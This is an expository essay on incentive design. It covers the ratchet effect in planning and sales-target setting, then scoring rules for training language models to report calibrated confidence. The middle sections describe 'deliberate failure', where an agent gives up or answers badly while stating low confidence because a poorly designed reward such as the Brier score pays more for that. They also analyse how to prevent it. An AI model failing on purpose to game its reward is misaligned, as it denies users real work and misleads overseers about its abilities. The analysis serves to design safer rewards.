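Weitzman takes the rule for raising targets as given. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, instead assume that planners cannot commit to any rule and set each year's terms to suit themselves after seeing the previous year's results.

In the earlier sales menu, a salesperson in a strong territory is left with $6,000 after effort this year under either contract, but the choice affects next year's pay. Choosing the high-share contract reveals that the territory is strong. The firm can then keep the $100 commission and raise next year's fixed charge to $4,000, leaving the salesperson only the $5,000 that another job would pay. If the salesperson chooses the low-share contract, the firm assumes the territory is weak and charges only $2,000 next year, which leaves $7,000. An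 honest choice therefore leaves the salesperson $2,000 worse off next year, so the firm has to pay that much extra in the first year to get one.

Cutting the first-year charge on the high-share contract by $2,000 won't work, because someone in a weak territory would take the contract, clear $6,000, and leave at the end of the year. The firm could avoid this by offering $150 per order less a charge of $6,250, which is worth $8,000 in a strong territory and only $5,000 in a weak one. But it would be paying $150 for orders worth $100. Over two years it would make $12,250 from the three territories, compared with $13,000 if it could commit to offering the original menu in both years.

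Freixas and colleagues work out the general case in which a planner offers one linear contract each year to a firm that is either productive or unproductive. The unproductive firm has no future surplus to protect, because the planner will leave it with none next year whatever it does. The productive firm weighs what it would lose this year by imitating an unproductive firm against what it would gain next year if the planner mistook it for one.

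- If imitation costs less than it gains, both firms produce the same amount and the planner learns nothing.
- If it costs more, the productive firm produces more and the planner learns which firm is which.
- In between, the productive firm imitates some of the time. High output gives it away, while low output only makes the planner more pessimistic.

Imitation usually costs more when the bonus per unit is higher, because the firm forgoes the bonus on every unit it holds back. In that case the best first-year bonus is at least as high as the best bonus for a single year. Freixas and colleagues also solve an example in which costs rise with the square of output. Write *v* for the value of a unit to the planner, after allowing for the cost of raising the money to pay for it, and *r* for the unproductive firm's productivity as a fraction of the productive firm's. The bonus that makes the productive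 firm reveal itself every time is

*v* × √(δ/(1 − *r*)).

With δ at 0.9, the planner has to pay 1.34 times the value of a unit if the unproductive firm is half as productive as the other, and 1.90 times if it is three quarters as productive. Similar firms are the most expensive to tell apart, and doing so is worth the least, so it can make sense for a planner to learn nothing in the first year. In other cases, the best plan can be to set first-year terms so hard that an unproductive firm shuts down, even though the planner would want it open if there were only one year.

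These results probably overstate how well the planner can do. Laffont and Tirole (1988) point out that concealment looks much less common in a model with only two kinds of firm than in one with a continuous range.

### Wine and spirits in Chile

Brahm and Poblete, in *Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm*, tested for the ratchet effect among 53 salespeople at CCU, Chile's largest drinks company. On average, 55 per cent of the salespeople's wages depended on the ratio of their sales to monthly goals, which supervisors set separately for each type of drink. They used 25 months of records to estimate how far each supervisor raised goals after good results. When sales beat a goal by 10 per cent, supervisors raised the next goal by 6 per cent on average, though individual supervisors ranged from little more than 1 per cent to the full 10.

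In August 2013 the company raised the sales goal for spirits by 15 per cent and cut the goal for wine by 15 per cent in two regions, chosen at random, and did the reverse in two others. In September it swapped the two treatments. The salespeople didn't know about the experiment. Because pay depended on the ratio of sales to goal, a lower wine goal made each bottle of wine add more to a salesperson's pay. Someone thinking only of this month should therefore sell more wine, while someone who expects higher sales now to raise later goals should stay close to the new goals.

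On average the changes had no effect on the mix of sales, but that average combined two groups that responded in opposite directions. Brahm and Poblete estimate that a 10 per cent rise in the wine goal relative to the spirits goal would lower wine sales relative to spirits by 10.4 per cent with no ratcheting, and raise them by 7.3 per cent with full ratcheting.

The experiment randomised the goals but not the supervisors, of whom there were only nine. After a correction for that small number, the difference between high and low ratcheting had a *p*-value of 0.14, so it could plausibly be due to chance. The experiment also measured only which drinks people sold, not how much the ratchet reduced total sales.

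Bojilov and colleagues used a reorganisation at the same company in August 2016 to estimate the ratchet's effect on total sales. About 320 salespeople moved from goals set by their supervisors to goals set by a published formula. If the ratchet had been holding sales back, those whose supervisors had ratcheted the most should have gained the most, and they did. Someone whose supervisor had ratcheted one standard deviation more than average increased sales by about 19 per cent more than the average salesperson. The response came within a month. Salespeople already on the formula showed no such pattern.

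Bojilov and colleagues calculate that eliminating supervisors' ratcheting would raise sales by 34 to 39 per cent, which they regard as an upper bound. In a check using data from before the reorganisation, people sold less under harsher supervisors, as the theory predicts, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

### When people don't notice the ratchet

Two large randomised trials in a warehouse found almost no ratchet effect (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2025, *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality, and Effort Provision*). The company paid a bonus based on speed relative to a target rate, and for some workers a faster pace now meant a harder target later. In the first trial, with 1,294 new employees, these workers slowed down by 0.1 per cent, although Abeler and colleagues calculated that fully rational workers would have slowed down by at least 5.5 per cent. In the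 second trial, with 1,447 workers over ten months, they slowed down by 1.0 per cent. Abeler and colleagues conclude that the workers did not take into account that working fast would make their later targets harder.

The workers did respond to pay, since their effort had risen by 12.5 per cent when the company first added bonuses with fixed target rates to hourly wages. In an online version of the task, only 19 per cent mentioned the future cost when asked for the best strategy. With a simpler pay scheme, 44 per cent did, and more held back. A ratchet therefore does more harm when people can easily see it. Bojilov and colleagues describe another experiment in which tree planters cut their effort by around 20 per cent when they knew that their piece rate would depend on how much they planted in the first few days.

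In laboratory experiments, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (*Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects when workers and firms had no alternative partners, and almost none when they did. The Chilean estimates may therefore be unusually large, because CCU dominates its industry and its salespeople may have had fewer other employers who could use their skills.

### Remedies and what they cost

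A planner can deal with the problem directly by committing to future terms in advance. Freixas and colleagues show that a planner who can commit never does worse than one who can't, because the planner can always promise to do what they would have done anyway. But a firm that commits then has to ignore what it learns. In the sales example, it would keep paying $6,000 to people it knows would stay for $5,000.

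A promise to keep the bonus rates fixed does little good unless it also covers the baseline. The Soviet government intended to fix the rates for five years, but the planners in the table above caused all the damage by raising the tentative target, without changing the rates. Even freezing the baseline for five years only postpones the problem if planners then reset it from the fifth year's output, because the manager can produce freely for four years and hold back in the last.

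Such promises are hard to keep. Freixas and colleagues note that a new planner may not feel bound by a predecessor's scheme, and that a plan covering everything the planner might learn would be very costly to write. The evidence that commitment helps comes mostly from senior managers. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) used surveys from 2011 to 2019 and found no sign that ratcheting weakened these managers' incentives, especially where long-term commitments were credible.

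A firm can also commit to a rule for revising targets, as CCU did. Its formula gave last month's sales a weight of 25 per cent, the two months before that 15 and 10 per cent, and the same month a year earlier 50 per cent. These weights add up to one, so each extra case sold still raises later goals by a full case in total, with half of the increase coming a year later. The rule took away the supervisors' discretion and delayed the penalty for selling more, but didn't reduce it. In 2017 a union told the company that its goals acted as a "brake on sales". Daily sales were also 18 per cent lower after people had passed their monthly goal than when they were below 80 per cent of it, though pay that levelled off above the goal could explain some of that.

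Rotating agents breaks the link in another way, because the person who reveals a territory's potential is no longer there when the target rises. None of these studies tested rotation, but the behaviour of CCU's newest salespeople hints at its effect. First-year staff responded to the changed goals as if the ratchet did not exist, and about 60 per cent of them left within the year, compared with 3 per cent of other staff. However, they may not have learned about the ratchet yet. Rotation also loses the knowledge that makes an agent's forecast useful, because someone new to a territory has little private information to report.

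Finally, a firm can set each person's target from other people's results. If the target is the average sales of ten people, an extra order raises the seller's own target by only a tenth of an order, and leaving each person's own sales out of the average removes the ratchet entirely. A target based on colleagues' results also adjusts for a recession that hits everyone. But it is fair only if the territories are alike. Someone who can reach 80 orders in a weak territory would face a target of 100 if colleagues in strong territories averaged 100, and the firm can't correct for this without asking about the territory again. The ten could also agree to hold back, which would lower everyone's target. Bojilov and colleagues cite laboratory work by Cardella and Depew in which people whose output was measured as a group restricted it only when they could talk to one another.

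## When does rewarding accurate confidence pay the agent to fail?

A manager facing a ratchet holds back this year to keep next year's target low. A badly designed reward can encourage holding back even on a single task. *Deliberate failure* means answering wrongly or not trying, while stating low confidence, because a predictable failure is rewarded more than an honest attempt. The Brier score alone can encourage deliberate failure, but a small change fixes this, and a simple test separates safe rewards from unsafe ones.

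Suppose an agent attempts a task that either succeeds or fails, such as a maths question, and states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Its reward is *f*(*c*) if it succeeds and *g*(*c*) if it fails. Correctness-only training, the usual way of training language models to reason, sets *f*(*c*) = 1 and *g*(*c*) = 0 for every *c*. If the reward is minus the Brier score, *f*(*c*) = −(1 − *c*)² and *g*(*c*) = −*c*².

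### One curve and two conditions

An agent that succeeds with probability *p* and states *c* earns *p* *f*(*c*) + (1 − *p*) *g*(*c*) on average. If it states *p* honestly, it earns the *truthful payoff*:

*V*(*p*) = *p* *f*(*p*) + (1 − *p*) *g*(*p*).

For a given stated confidence *c*, the average reward is a straight line in *p*. It runs from *g*(*c*), when the agent is sure to fail, to *f*(*c*), when it is sure to succeed. The agent chooses among these lines by choosing which confidence to state. Honesty maximizes the average reward if, at every *p*, the line for *c* = *p* is the highest. *V* then follows the upper edge of all the lines, which can only bend upwards, so honesty requires *V* to be convex.

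The argument also works in reverse, as a diagram in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) illustrates. For any convex curve, the height of the tangent at *c* gives *g*(*c*) at *p* = 0 and *f*(*c*) at *p* = 1. A false report puts the agent on the wrong tangent, which lies on or below the curve, and the gap between the two is the expected reward the agent loses.

To keep an agent trying, *V* must rise with its chance of success, or at least never fall. An agent can always lower that chance, even if it can't raise it. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how. An agent that could get 40 per cent of its answers right can try on a random quarter of the questions and write gibberish on the rest. It then succeeds 10 per cent of the time and can honestly state 10 per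 cent confidence on every question. If *V* is higher at 10 per cent than at 40, this earns the agent more reward.

The tangent at *c* has slope *f*(*c*) − *g*(*c*), because it goes from *g*(*c*) at *p* = 0 to *f*(*c*) at *p* = 1. Since *V* is convex, its slope never decreases, so if *V* is not falling at *p* = 0, it never falls. A designer therefore only has to check that, at a stated confidence close to zero, the reward for success is at least as large as the reward for failure.

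The table gives the truthful payoff under four rewards.

| Chance of success | Brier score alone | 1 for success, Brier weight 1 | 1 for success, Brier weight 2 | 1 for success, log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
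| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the Brier score alone, *V*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), which falls until *p* reaches one half. An agent whose chance of success is below one half therefore scores higher if it lowers that chance slightly. A stronger agent can also gain by failing on purpose and reporting zero confidence, which earns 0. Even with a 90 per cent chance of success, it would average −0.09 by trying.

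Adding a reward of 1 for success adds *p* to the curve, giving *V*(*p*) = *p*², which increases all the way from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1. Reporting *c* instead of *p* still lowers the expected reward by (*p* − *c*)², because adding a straight line to a curve doesn't change its curvature. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained language models with this combined reward and proved that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and reports that likelihood honestly.

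### How heavily can a reward weigh the forecast?

If the Brier score has weight *k*, the truthful payoff is

*V*(*p*) = *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *k*)*p* + *kp*².

The slope at zero is 1 − *k*, so the reward is safe only if *k* is at most 1. When *k* is 2, the curve falls until *p* is 25 per cent and returns to zero only at 50 per cent. An agent with a 40 per cent chance of success would gain by improving a little, but it would gain more by giving up.

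When effort is free, such an agent either tries its best or fails completely, because a convex curve is always highest at one end of a range. At a weight of 2, it would abandon every task on which it had less than a 50% chance of succeeding and work normally on the others. This can be hard to notice because, as Tan and colleagues point out, a model's overall accuracy may rise during training while it gives up on some questions.

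The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives ln *c* for a success and ln(1 − *c*) for a failure. Adding 1 for success does not stop it from rewarding failure. An agent that states 1 per cent confidence receives 1 − 4.6 = −3.6 if it succeeds, but loses only 0.01 if it fails. A larger reward for success only moves the problem to lower confidences, because ln *c* falls without limit as *c* approaches zero. At equal weights, the agent does better to fail on purpose whenever its chance of success is below about 65 per cent.

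Damani and colleagues show that a proper scoring rule can be made safe in this way if it is bounded. The extra reward for success must be at least as large as the biggest advantage the score ever gives failure over success at the same stated confidence. For the Brier score that advantage is at most 1, which is why *k* = 1 is the limit. For the log score it can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed reward is enough.

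Clipping the reports fixes the log score. If the agent cannot report a confidence below some minimum, the penalty for an unexpected success is limited, and *V* below the minimum is the tangent at that point. The reward is then safe if success earns at least as much as failure at the minimum. For a log score of weight *k*, the lowest safe minimum is 1/(1 + e^(1/*k*)). With a weight of 1 that is 27 per cent, so the agent could not report a hopeless task as less likely to succeed than a hard one. Tan and colleagues let their models state 101 levels of confidence, the lowest of which counts as 1/202, and give one version of the log score a weight of 0.19. A success at the lowest level then earns 0 and a failure earns −0.001, so the reward is safe by a narrow margin.

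### A scoring rule is a menu

An agent that states a confidence *c* is choosing a linear contract, just as it would by giving a forecast under Chen's curved version of Gonik's plan. It receives the fixed sum *g*(*c*) whatever happens, and a bonus of *f*(*c*) − *g*(*c*) if it succeeds. This bonus equals the slope *V*′(*c*). Under the reward that gives *V*(*p*) = *p*², for example, the fixed sum is −*c*² and the bonus is 2*c*.

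| Stated confidence | Charge | Bonus for success | Average if true chance is 30% | Average if true chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.60 | **0.09** | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 1.80 | −0.27 | **0.81** |

An agent that expects to succeed accepts a large charge in return for a large bonus, as the salesperson in a strong territory did. It also keeps more, and the extra is its information rent.

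Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, describe such menus as a sale of shares. In their model, an expert recommends an action, the principal takes it, and the expert's reward depends on the forecast and the result. In a simple example, each share pays 1 if the task succeeds. The price starts at zero and rises steadily as the agent buys, reaching 0.5 after one share and 1 after two. An agent with a 30 per cent chance of success buys until the price reaches 0.3, because buying more would cost more than the expected payout. It ends up with 0.6 of a share for a total of 0.09, which is the 30 per cent contract in the table. The price at which it stops reveals how likely it thinks success is, and owning shares gives it a reason to succeed.

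Deliberate failure corresponds to selling short, which means holding a negative number of shares and profiting when the project goes badly. Under the Brier score alone, the bonus for success at confidence *c* is 2*c* − 1, which is negative when *c* is below one half. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a safe rule never lets the expert hold a negative number of shares.

They also prove that such a rule can give strict incentives for honesty about only one feature of the outcome, its expected value to the principal. This is not a restriction when a task simply succeeds or fails, because the probability of success determines the whole distribution of outcomes. With many possible outcomes, a reward for predicting anything else about them can lead the expert to recommend a predictable action over a good one. In their example, the best action has several equally likely outcomes and a bad action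 has one certain outcome. With ten equally likely outcomes, the version of the Brier score they use would give an honest expert 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

The Soviet bonus formula, which asks for a percentile of output, has this weakness. In the earlier example, a factory whose output was equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120 units earned an average bonus of 97,000 roubles with the best target. If the manager could switch to a method that always produced 98 units, the bonus would rise to 98,000 roubles, although average output would fall from 100 units to 98. Planners who want as much output as possible would not accept that, though those who badly need a dependable supply might.

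### From students' tests to language models

The honesty condition is much older than language model training. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) looked for ways to score tests in which students give probabilities, so that students at any level of knowledge do best by stating their probabilities honestly. They worked out the general form of such scores for questions with two possible answers. They also described a truncated log score, an early form of clipping.

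Their general form does not guarantee effort in the sense needed here, and it hardly has to for a test whose answers are already fixed, because a student who gives a statement a 30 per cent chance of being true cannot make it false. Learning more about the question moves the student's probability towards 0 or 1, and the Brier score rewards movement in either direction. The score's low point at one half is therefore harmless on such a test. It becomes a problem only when the probability is the agent's own chance of success, because the agent can then bring that chance to zero by not trying.

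Shi and colleagues studied forecasters who can change the outcome. They characterised all the proper scoring rules that never reward an action that harms the principal, and extended this to cases where the forecaster can take only certain actions or the designer is unsure what the principal wants. When the only outcomes are success and failure, and the principal prefers success, their requirement means that success must never earn a lower reward than failure at any stated confidence.

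Bacon and colleagues found the corresponding rules for completion times, and note that an extended version of Shi's result would also yield them. Suppose a software task can take up to 20 days before the company notices that something is wrong. If *x* is the number of days it takes and *r* is the forecast, one safe score is

(20 − *x*)² − (*x* − *r*)².

On the earlier ten-day job, honestly forecasting ten days and finishing in ten scores 100. Forecasting fifteen days and finishing in ten scores 75, and forecasting fifteen and taking fifteen scores 25. For any forecast below 20 days, finishing sooner raises the score. If the manager and the worker both receive this score, they cannot gain by agreeing on a slow schedule, whereas they could under the earlier pair of scores. The combined reward for success and confidence has the same structure, since its average is *p*² − (*p* − *c*)².

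The theorem of Tan and colleagues states the conditions for success and failure in full. It covers rewards that change smoothly with the stated confidence. Such a reward makes both honesty and best effort optimal if and only if there is a function *u*(*c*), never negative, such that

- *f* rises at the rate (1 − *c*)*u*(*c*);
- *g* falls at the rate *cu*(*c*);
- *f* is at least as large as *g* as *c* approaches zero.

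The first two conditions secure honesty. An agent that raises its stated confidence slightly above 80 per cent gains 0.2*u* if it succeeds and loses 0.8*u* if it fails, where *u* measures how sharply *V* bends at that point. If its true chance of success is 80 per cent, it succeeds four times for every failure on average, so the gains and losses cancel and it has no reason to raise its stated confidence. If *u* is positive everywhere, honesty and best effort are strictly better than the alternatives.

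Correctness-only training passes the weak form of the test. Its *V* is the straight line *p*, so the agent always gains by succeeding more often, but *u* is zero and misreporting confidence doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

### Averaging over thresholds

Tan and colleagues also derive the same family of rewards from a marking scheme that Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 to discourage language models from guessing. The examiner announces a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 for 75 per cent and 9 for 90 per cent. With a threshold of 75 per cent, an agent with an 80 per cent chance of being right averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 by answering. An agent with a 70 per cent chance would average −0.2, so it should abstain.

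A single threshold shows only whether the agent's confidence is above or below it. An examiner can learn more by asking for the confidence *c* first and then drawing the threshold *t* at random. If *t* is below *c*, the answer counts; otherwise the agent gets 0, as if it had abstained. The agent does best by stating its true probability of being right, because the answer then counts exactly when its expected reward is above 0. Deliberate failure never helps, since a right answer earns more than a wrong one when the answer counts, and both earn 0 when it does not.

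In practice nobody has to draw a threshold, because the examiner can pay the average. If *w*(*t*) is the weight on each threshold, the average rewards are

*f*(*c*) = ∫₀ᶜ *w*(*t*) d*t* and *g*(*c*) = −∫₀ᶜ *w*(*t*) *t*/(1 − *t*) d*t*.

If all thresholds are equally likely, *f*(*c*) = *c* and *g*(*c*) = *c* + ln(1 − *c*). If lower thresholds are more likely, with weight 2(1 − *t*), then *f*(*c*) = 2*c* − *c*² and *g*(*c*) = −*c*². This reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus the Brier score. Tan and colleagues prove that this method produces every reward that satisfies their theorem, provided the designer can also add a fixed amount for success and an equal or smaller one for failure.

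The certainty-based marking used at UCL also fits this pattern, but in steps. Moving from low to middle certainty adds 1 mark for a right answer and subtracts 2 for a wrong one, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. Moving from middle to high adds another 1 or subtracts another 4, which corresponds to a threshold of 80 per cent.

Sometimes the principal would rather have no answer than a doubtful one. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing a confidence level and subtracting from *f* and *g* their original values at that level. If the level is 30 per cent and the original payoff is *p*², the new payoff is (*p* − 0.3)². Although this payoff rises with *p* above 30 per cent, an agent that fails on purpose and states zero gets 0.09, which an honest attempt beats only when its chance of success is above 60 per cent. The agent would therefore give up far more often than the principal intended.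 A simpler design keeps the original reward and gives 0.09 for abstaining. The agent then attempts only the tasks on which its chance is above 30 per cent, because an honest attempt yields *p*².

### Why honest rewards can still discourage hard work

None of these conditions accounts for the burden of effort. They ensure that an agent never gains by failing on purpose, but not that it gains enough from success to make trying worthwhile. In an invented example, the agent's chance of success equals its effort *e*, between 0 and 1, and effort reduces its payoff by *de*²/2, where *d* is the difficulty of the task. If the agent receives 1 for success and nothing for its forecast, it chooses *e* = 1/*d*, or full effort if 1/*d* is more than 1. With *V*(*p*) = *p*², its net payoff is *e*²(1 − *d*/2), so it makes full effort if *d* is below 2 and none if *d* is above 2.

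| Task | Effort under success-only pay | Effort when *V*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| Easier (*d* = 1.25) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Harder (*d* = 2.5) | 0.4 | 0 |

On the harder task, an effort of 0.4 costs the agent 0.2. Success-only pay returns 0.4 for that effort, but the honest reward returns only 0.16, so the agent does better by making no effort and truthfully reporting that it will fail.

Every strictly honest reward on this scale has this effect to some degree. If certain failure earns 0 and certain success earns 1, a convex curve between them must start with a slope below 1 and finish with a slope above 1. It therefore rewards improvement less than a success-only reward does on tasks where the agent is weak, and more on tasks where it is already strong. The designer can choose only where the curve bends. The next table compares four rewards on this scale, including one that Tan and colleagues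 call Overconfidence-4, which gives extra weight to low thresholds. The middle columns show how much an agent with a 70 per cent chance of success loses by misstating that chance.

| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% | Slope of *V* at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.58 |
| 1 for success, minus Brier score | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.40 |
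| All thresholds equally likely | 0.130 | 0.047 | 0.22 |

The last reward penalises overconfidence almost three times as heavily as underconfidence, which suits a principal for whom a confident mistake is disastrous. But at a 20 per cent chance of success, it rewards improvement only about half as much as the Brier-based reward does. Overconfidence-4 gives a stronger incentive for effort on hard tasks, but it penalises overconfidence less than underconfidence.

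A principal can also reduce the weight on the forecast. With a Brier weight of 0.2, the agent in the illustration would choose an effort of 0.38 on the harder task, close to the 0.4 it chooses under success-only pay. Any dishonest forecast would still lower the agent's expected reward, but only by a fifth as much as under the full weight, so a modest outside motive could outweigh the loss. The principal can instead keep the full Brier penalty and pay 2 for success, which would bring full effort on both tasks but is expensive for a firm that pays its agents in money.

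The cost of effort gives the agent no reason to lie, because once the agent has decided how hard to work, that cost is the same whatever the agent states. The agent is more likely to lie if it has a stake in what the principal does with the forecast. In an example from Boutilier, a mayor asks a forecaster about the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor books the hall if the stated chance is at least 50 per cent, the owner pays the forecaster $5 when that happens, and the fee for the forecast is $100 × (1 − Brier score). If the true chance is 40 per cent, stating 50 per cent lowers the average fee by $1 but earns the forecaster $5 from the owner. The forecaster will lie whenever the true chance is between about 28 and 50 per cent. The mayor can restore honesty by paying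 an extra $5 whenever the ceremony is in the park, but only if the mayor knows about the arrangement and how much it is worth. Boutilier shows that a mayor with only a rough idea of the forecaster's stake can still limit how far the forecast strays from the truth. A reward curve that bends more sharply near 50 per cent makes that limit tighter.

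## What does it take to make the agent find out how likely it is to succeed?

An agent's honest forecast is of little use to the principal if the agent has only a vague idea of its chances. A salesperson can call customers before forecasting their orders, and a programmer can read the old code before estimating whether a repair will work. This effort improves the forecast without necessarily improving the result. Braverman and Oshri (2018), in *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures*, point out that a proper scoring rule assumes the expert already has a belief to report. Their example is a medical expert who needs to run an expensive test to form an opinion about a patient. The expert may do better to skip the test and honestly report a guess.

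### What the Brier score pays for research

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50 per cent chance (the *prior*), and research would change that estimate to 20 or 80 per cent (the *posterior*) with equal probability. The forecaster's fee is $100 × (1 − Brier score).

A forecaster who does no research and states 50 per cent earns $75, while one who does the research and states 20 or 80 per cent earns $84 on average. The research is therefore worth $9 to the forecaster. If it costs $10, the forecaster will skip it and state 50 per cent, which is still an honest estimate.

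The agent's gain from research is its average truthful payoff at the posteriors minus its truthful payoff at the prior. This gain is never negative, because honesty requires a payoff curve that bends upwards. For the Brier score, it equals the average squared change in the estimate, here 0.3², or 0.09. Adding a reward for success doesn't change this gain, because the reward adds a straight line to the curve and the posteriors average out to the prior. Under correctness-only training, the whole curve is a straight line, so the reward gives the agent no reason to learn its chances.

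The principal could pay for the $10 study by raising the maximum fee from $100 to about $112. If the budget is fixed, the principal has to change the shape of the rule instead.

### Putting the whole reward at the prior

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, looked for the rule that makes research most valuable when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. In the example, the best rule asks the forecaster to predict whether the event will happen, and pays 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A guess is right half the time and a researched answer is right 80 per cent of the time, so research raises the expected payment by 0.30, compared with 0.09 under the Brier score.

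The limit on payments restricts how much the payoff curve can bend in total. The Brier score spreads the bend evenly over all probabilities, while the bet puts it all at the prior. The bet's curve is therefore V-shaped, with its lowest point at the prior, so research raises the expected payoff whichever way it moves the forecaster's estimate. The bet's advantage is proportionally larger when research reveals less. If research moved the estimate only to 45 or 55 per cent, it would be worth 0.05 under the bet and 0.0025 under the Brier score.

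When the prior is not one half, the best rule gives a larger reward for correctly predicting the rarer outcome. Li and colleagues had in mind students who mark one another's homework by predicting the teaching staff's decisions. Suppose 80 per cent of submissions meet a criterion, and skimming one moves a student's estimate to 70 or 90 per cent. The best rule gives a reward of 1 for correctly predicting a failure and 0.25 for correctly predicting a pass. A student who doesn't read the submission earns 0.20 on average with either prediction, and skimming adds about 0.06. Under the Brier score, skimming would add 0.01.

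Homework usually has several criteria, and averaging a separate score for each can greatly weaken the incentive to read. Suppose there are ten criteria, each met by half of the submissions, and reading has a one in ten chance of settling each. If the ten scores are averaged, reading is worth 0.05. If students can choose the one criterion on which the staff will score them, reading is worth 0.33, because there is a good chance that it will settle at least one.

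The principal has to know the prior to design such a rule, but not what the research might reveal. In the first example, putting the lowest point of the V at 55 per cent would reduce the value of research from 0.30 to 0.23. The Brier score can be used without knowing the prior, and Li and colleagues prove that no other rule designed without that knowledge can do more than 32 times better in the worst case. This guarantee is weak, but it does mean that no such rule is far better than the Brier score in every case.

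The principal also learns very little from the bet, since a forecaster with a posterior of 60 per cent gives the same answer as one with 95. Mixing in some of the Brier score fixes this and only slightly weakens the incentive to do the research. With a maximum fee of $100, a mix of nine parts bet to one part Brier score would make the research worth $27.90 to the forecaster, and reporting an honest probability would be strictly best. But overstating 80 per cent as 90 would cost the forecaster only 10 cents on average.

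An agent forecasting its own success could exploit the bet by predicting failure and then failing on purpose. A safe version pays 0.5 for a forecast below one half, whether the agent succeeds or fails, and otherwise pays 1 for success and 0 for failure. The same research is then worth 0.15. No safe reward in this range can make it worth more, because the slope of the truthful payoff has to stay between 0 and 1. However, the safe version's payoff is flat below one half, so an agent with a 20 per cent chance of success has no reason to raise it to 40 per cent.

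Even the best rule can cost the principal much more than the research. Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, consider research that costs *c* and reveals the answer to an even-odds question with probability *p*. To motivate the research, the principal must be able to pay at least 2*c*/*p* for a right answer. If a $10 study works half the time, the principal pays $40 for a right answer, $20 for admitting ignorance and nothing for a wrong answer. The principal pays $30 on average for $10 worth of research, because an agent who does no research can still collect $20 by admitting ignorance.

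### How much research?

A principal can avoid this extra expense if the agent can lose money. In *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, an early treatment of the problem, Osband (1989) studied a forecaster who can buy precision at a constant price per unit, when the planner can verify neither the price nor the precision.

Suppose a planner loses $1 times the square of the forecast error, and the forecaster must spend $10,000/*v* on research to reduce the average squared error to *v*. A forecaster who bears the whole loss chooses *v* = 100. The planning loss and the research then cost $100 each, the lowest possible total. A forecaster who bears a quarter of the loss stops at *v* = 200, which costs $200 in planning losses and $50 in research.

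*Optimal Incentive Contracts for Experts* (Köhler, 2004) describes Osband's solution as selling the project to the agent. A planner who doesn't know the forecaster's costs sells only a fraction of it, to reduce the information rent. Osband also found that letting forecasters choose from a menu of contracts according to their expertise tends to be much less valuable than making them compete. Braverman and Oshri's mechanism makes experts compete in an auction. If the best expert could produce $100 of value after research costs and the second best $80, the best gets the job and keeps $20, and the principal gets $80. Competition is harder to arrange for self-assessments, because rivals may not know enough about someone else's territory or code to bid.

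When the agent cannot lose money, the best contract can tie the reward to what the new evidence alone suggests, even when the best forecast is different. Suppose past sales suggest demand of 100 units, a new study suggests 120, and the two are equally reliable. The best forecast is 110, but in Köhler's model the expert should be rewarded only if demand turns out close to 120. Rewarding the expert when demand is close to 110 would partly reward them for repeating what everyone already knew. Köhler attributes the more usual practice of rewarding experts whose recommendations prove right to the principal's uncertainty about the experts' costs. In that case, the recommendation also reveals how much research the expert did.

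*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) studies a forecaster who buys evidence and chooses when to stop. The forecaster must state the chance that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow, and can flip it today at a fixed cost per flip. The flips could represent runs of an expensive weather simulation.

Suppose the forecaster starts with no idea of the coin's bias and receives $100 × (1 − Brier score). The first flip is worth $2.78. After *n* flips split about evenly between heads and tails, one more is worth roughly $25/(*n* + 3)². At 10 cents a flip, the forecaster stops after about 13. Quadrupling the $100 would raise that only to about 29, because each new flip changes the estimate less than the one before. The even-odds bet would work badly here because, after 12 heads in 15 flips, the forecaster is almost sure that the coin favours heads and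 has little reason to continue, although the chance of heads could still plausibly be 60 or 90 per cent.

Neyman and colleagues derive an index for each proper scoring rule that measures the expected error of the final forecast, and find the rule with the lowest index. Li and colleagues note that this ranking applies as the cost of a coin flip approaches zero. In that limit, the forecaster learns the coin's bias almost perfectly under any of the rules, so the choice of rule matters less than it does for a single expensive study.

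### Forecasters who dislike risk

Research creates another problem for a cautious agent, because an informed forecast can be riskier to report. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75 per cent chance of success. Under the $100 Brier fee, reporting 75 per cent earns $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, or $81.25 on average. Reporting 50 per cent earns $75 whether or not the project succeeds, and a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer that.

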